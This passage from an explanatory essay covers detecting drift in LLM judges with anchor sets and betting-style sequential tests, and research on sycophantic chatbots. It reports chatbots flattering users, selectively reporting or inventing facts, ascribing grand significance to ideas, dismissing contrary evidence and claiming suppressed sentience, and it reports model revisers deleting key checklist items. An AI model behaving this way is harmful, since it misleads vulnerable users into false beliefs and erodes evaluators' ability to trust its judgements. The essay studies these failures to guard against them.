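Single scores are noisy, so the company needs a rule for deciding when the gap has really moved. Li's rule resembles a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each anchor that the judge has become harsher. Li first rescales each gap so that it lies between 0 and 1:

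$$g_i = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2}$$

If *q* is the average of *g* at the start and *λ* is the size of the bet, each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q - g_i)$$

In the example, *q* is 0.51. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* also averages 0.51, and the gambler makes no profit on average. If the judge has become harsher, *g* averages 0.46. With *λ* at 1, and ignoring noise, the gambler's money then grows by 5 per cent per anchor and passes £20 after 62 anchors, or about 310 answers if every fifth answer is an anchor.

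The £20 threshold is useful because of Ville's inequality, which implies that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying his money by 20, however long he plays. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, so the chance that either raises a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. Because this limit holds however long they play, the company can check the results after every answer. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated such a test after every new anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset where nothing had changed.

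Li tested the method on two datasets that people had already scored, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items. One change was a real switch of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt.

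| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the more lenient judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Blamed the judge after the stricter prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Detected a real fall in the system's quality | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Wrongly blamed the judge when nothing had changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The stricter prompt is the better test of the method. The alarm responds only to falls in scores, so a lenient judge, which raises them, could never have set it off. With the stricter prompt, the method identified the system as the cause in the other ten runs on chatbot answers. The system had also got worse in half of the 120 runs, but Li's rule still treats the judge as the cause, since nobody can trust a system alarm from a judge that has changed.

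The number of anchors matters a lot. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the more lenient judge in 4 of 60 runs. The larger set-up cost about 64 per cent as much as having the expensive judge score everything. The runs are repeated samples from only two real changes, so they don't show how well the method would work with a wide range of new judges.

### What an anchor cannot detect

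An anchor set can't reveal that its labels were wrong from the start. Suppose the people who labelled the anchors mistook length for quality, and the judge does the same. The gap between the judge's scores and the labels stays near zero, so no alarm goes off however many poor, long answers the judge approves. If a better judge replaces this one and marks the long answers down, the gap changes and the alarm wrongly indicates that the judging has got worse. Somebody still has to check whether a detected change was for the worse.

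The alarm can also miss changes that cancel out, because it follows the average gap on each criterion. A judge that became harsher on half the anchors and equally more generous on the other half would look unchanged. Zhang and Yang's reordered proposals show that this is a realistic concern. Similarly, if a judge changed only on questions about computer code, the average over all topics would barely move. The anchors also may not represent the material that the judge now grades. For example, the new Gemma model is much stricter on the small test set than on the larger pool.

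Li acknowledges another limit. If people come to mean something different by "helpful", the old labels no longer reflect their standard, and a judge that disagrees with those labels is not at fault. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

### How an agreeable chatbot misleads an ideal reasoner

Standards can also slip within a single conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her idea is any good usually reveals what she hopes to hear. If the chatbot tends to agree with her, part of what she takes for evidence is her own opinion repeated. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this could mislead someone who reasons perfectly.

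In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts out 50 per cent confident that they are. In each round, she says they are either "safe" or "dangerous", and the probability that she says "dangerous" equals her current confidence that they are. The chatbot looks at two new facts and tells her about one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot picked its fact at random.

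Each fact she hears therefore multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She reaches 99 per cent confidence in the danger once she has heard 12 more facts for it than for safety, since 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130.

An impartial chatbot reports a fact that suggests danger only 40 per cent of the time, so the user almost always learns the truth. A fully agreeable chatbot says whatever supports the opinion she has just given, inventing it if necessary. If she leans towards believing there is danger, she voices that view more often, hears more support for it and becomes more convinced. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of agreeableness. With the fully agreeable chatbot, half the users became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood. Even a chatbot that flattered in one round out of ten misled significantly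 more users than an impartial one.

The obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. It can then flatter her only by choosing which true fact to report. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her if at least one of the two facts points that way, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. When she says that they are safe, it reports a fact for danger only if both facts point that way, which has a probability of 0.4², or 0.16. If *q* is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that she hears a fact for danger is

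$$0.64\,q + 0.16\,(1 - q)$$

This exceeds one half once *q* is above about 0.71. The truthful flatterer tends to bring her back towards the truth below that level, but makes her more wrong on average above it. A lying flatterer would start to push her the wrong way once *q* passed 0.5. Limiting a chatbot to true statements therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, and the simulations show the same result.

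Warning the user helps too. Chandra and colleagues told the user exactly how the chatbot flatters, but not how often. Far fewer of these users became confident of the falsehood, but at moderate levels of flattery, more still did than with an impartial chatbot. A flattering chatbot that told only truths was more dangerous to warned users than one that lied, probably because selected truths are harder to detect statistically.

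The model concerns a plain fact, so it applies to "my idea is important" only if some facts bear on importance and the user knows how they do. The user in the model also gets no information from newspapers or friends. The unwarned user is "ideal" only in that she calculates correctly, since she is mistaken about her source.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Real conversations of this kind are hard to obtain. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected them from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, now an old model. About half the users had come to believe in scientific theories of their own, such as a way to travel faster than light.

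The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for them. On average across users, 37.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These are value judgements about ideas that mostly had no basis.

The figure is probably too high. Moore and colleagues had human raters check a sample of messages, and a majority agreed with only 4 of the 13 that the model had flagged for grand significance. The raters also often disagreed with one another about this category. Across all 28 categories, the model's labels matched the human majority's on 78 per cent of the sampled messages.

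The chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against the user's beliefs. The model flagged this in 2.7 per cent of chatbot messages on average, and at least five times in 16 of the 19 users' logs. This rate is very uncertain, because people checked 20 messages for this category and confirmed no cases. The researchers found clearer examples by reading the logs. When one user's method failed to find a factor on its first run, the chatbot replied that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". That might have been a fair answer if the chatbot had also explained what result in Phase 2 would count against the idea. Without that explanation, the reply is the kind of defence Lakatos called degenerating.

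These users volunteered because something had gone badly wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often chatbots flatter people in general, or how many people they harm. It has no comparison group either. Conversations tended to continue longer after a message that ascribed grand significance, but people already absorbed in an idea might both attract such messages and keep talking.

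Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that "AI psychosis" is a new disorder, but they describe a danger that fits these logs, which they call "existential drift". People normally keep in touch with reality partly through other people. Because talking to a chatbot can feel like talking to a person, users may believe they still share a world with someone while they withdraw into a private one.

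### Comparing the remedies

Locking a rubric prevents unnoticed edits, but it doesn't control how the judge applies the rubric. The new Mistral model gave nearly every proposal the same score, even though it received the same rubric as the old one. Asgari and colleagues tried a looser lock that let a model revise a checklist but protected every item that came from a person or from labelled examples. This preserved the question about other weaknesses. However, it let through some harmful new requirements, because it blocked a requirement only if more than half of all reports failed it.

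Fixed labels can detect that kind of damage, but only in the cases they cover. In another trial, the researchers accepted a revision only if the checklist still did well on labelled reports from four of the 12 systems. This test rejected all but one of the harmful revisions. The exception changed no verdicts on reports from those four systems, but on the other eight it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 96 to 71 per cent.

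The most reliable method combined the lock with a record of what each item contributed. Items get credit for failing a flawed report and blame for failing a correct one, shared equally among all the items that failed it. A reviser may not delete an item that was the only one to catch some flawed report, or add an item that receives any blame. The method kept nine of ten checklists close to their original quality. In the unprotected revisions, the models deleted 186 items, of which 78 were the only ones to catch some flawed report and just two had ever failed a correct one.

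Outcomes can correct an error that the labels and the judge share. If intruders get in through a weakness that a security report left out, the report was bad, however highly it was rated. But outcomes arrive late, if at all, and somebody has to decide which of them matter.

In conversation, outside challenge is often the quickest remedy, and the model of the vaccine sceptic suggests how much she needs. Without any, the truthful flatterer makes her more wrong if she is more than 71 per cent confident in the falsehood. If she also hears one randomly chosen true fact from a friend in every round, that threshold rises to about 92 per cent. With two such facts per round, she moves towards the truth on average, however sure she is of the falsehood.

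This assumes that she trusts her friend as much as the chatbot. One of the 19 users showed a chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that the discovery was something "they have worked very hard to suppress". Anyone who believes that will take the next objection as further proof. Asking for outside opinions is probably much easier before becoming confident than afterwards.

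### When the fixed standard is wrong

One could object that these safeguards protect whatever standard people started with. Labels from 1950, for example, would have kept a judge tied to the prejudices of that time. Asgari and colleagues' results support the objection. Their hand-written checklists caught none of the reports that left out an unanticipated weakness. Self-review badly damaged the checklists in other ways, but it raised the share of these reports caught to as much as 92 per cent, so locking the original checklists would have preserved a serious blind spot.

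To avoid this drift, evaluators should keep a standard fixed while measuring with it and change it openly between measurements. A school that wants to add friendship to its criteria in the third year of a phone ban should record the change and the reason for it, then apply the new criteria to the first two years as well, and to schools without a ban. These comparisons will make it obvious if the new criteria favour the ban only in the year when the head teacher needed good news. The school can also apply Lakatos's test by writing down what it expects to find among pupils it hasn't yet surveyed.

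Relabelling an anchor set needs similar care. People who have read a model's grades every day for a year may have adopted its standards, and their new labels could then hide the drift that the anchors were meant to reveal. It would be safer to include some labellers who have never seen the model's grades, and to keep the old labels alongside the new ones. Where the two sets differ, someone should have to explain what people have since learned that makes the new labels better.
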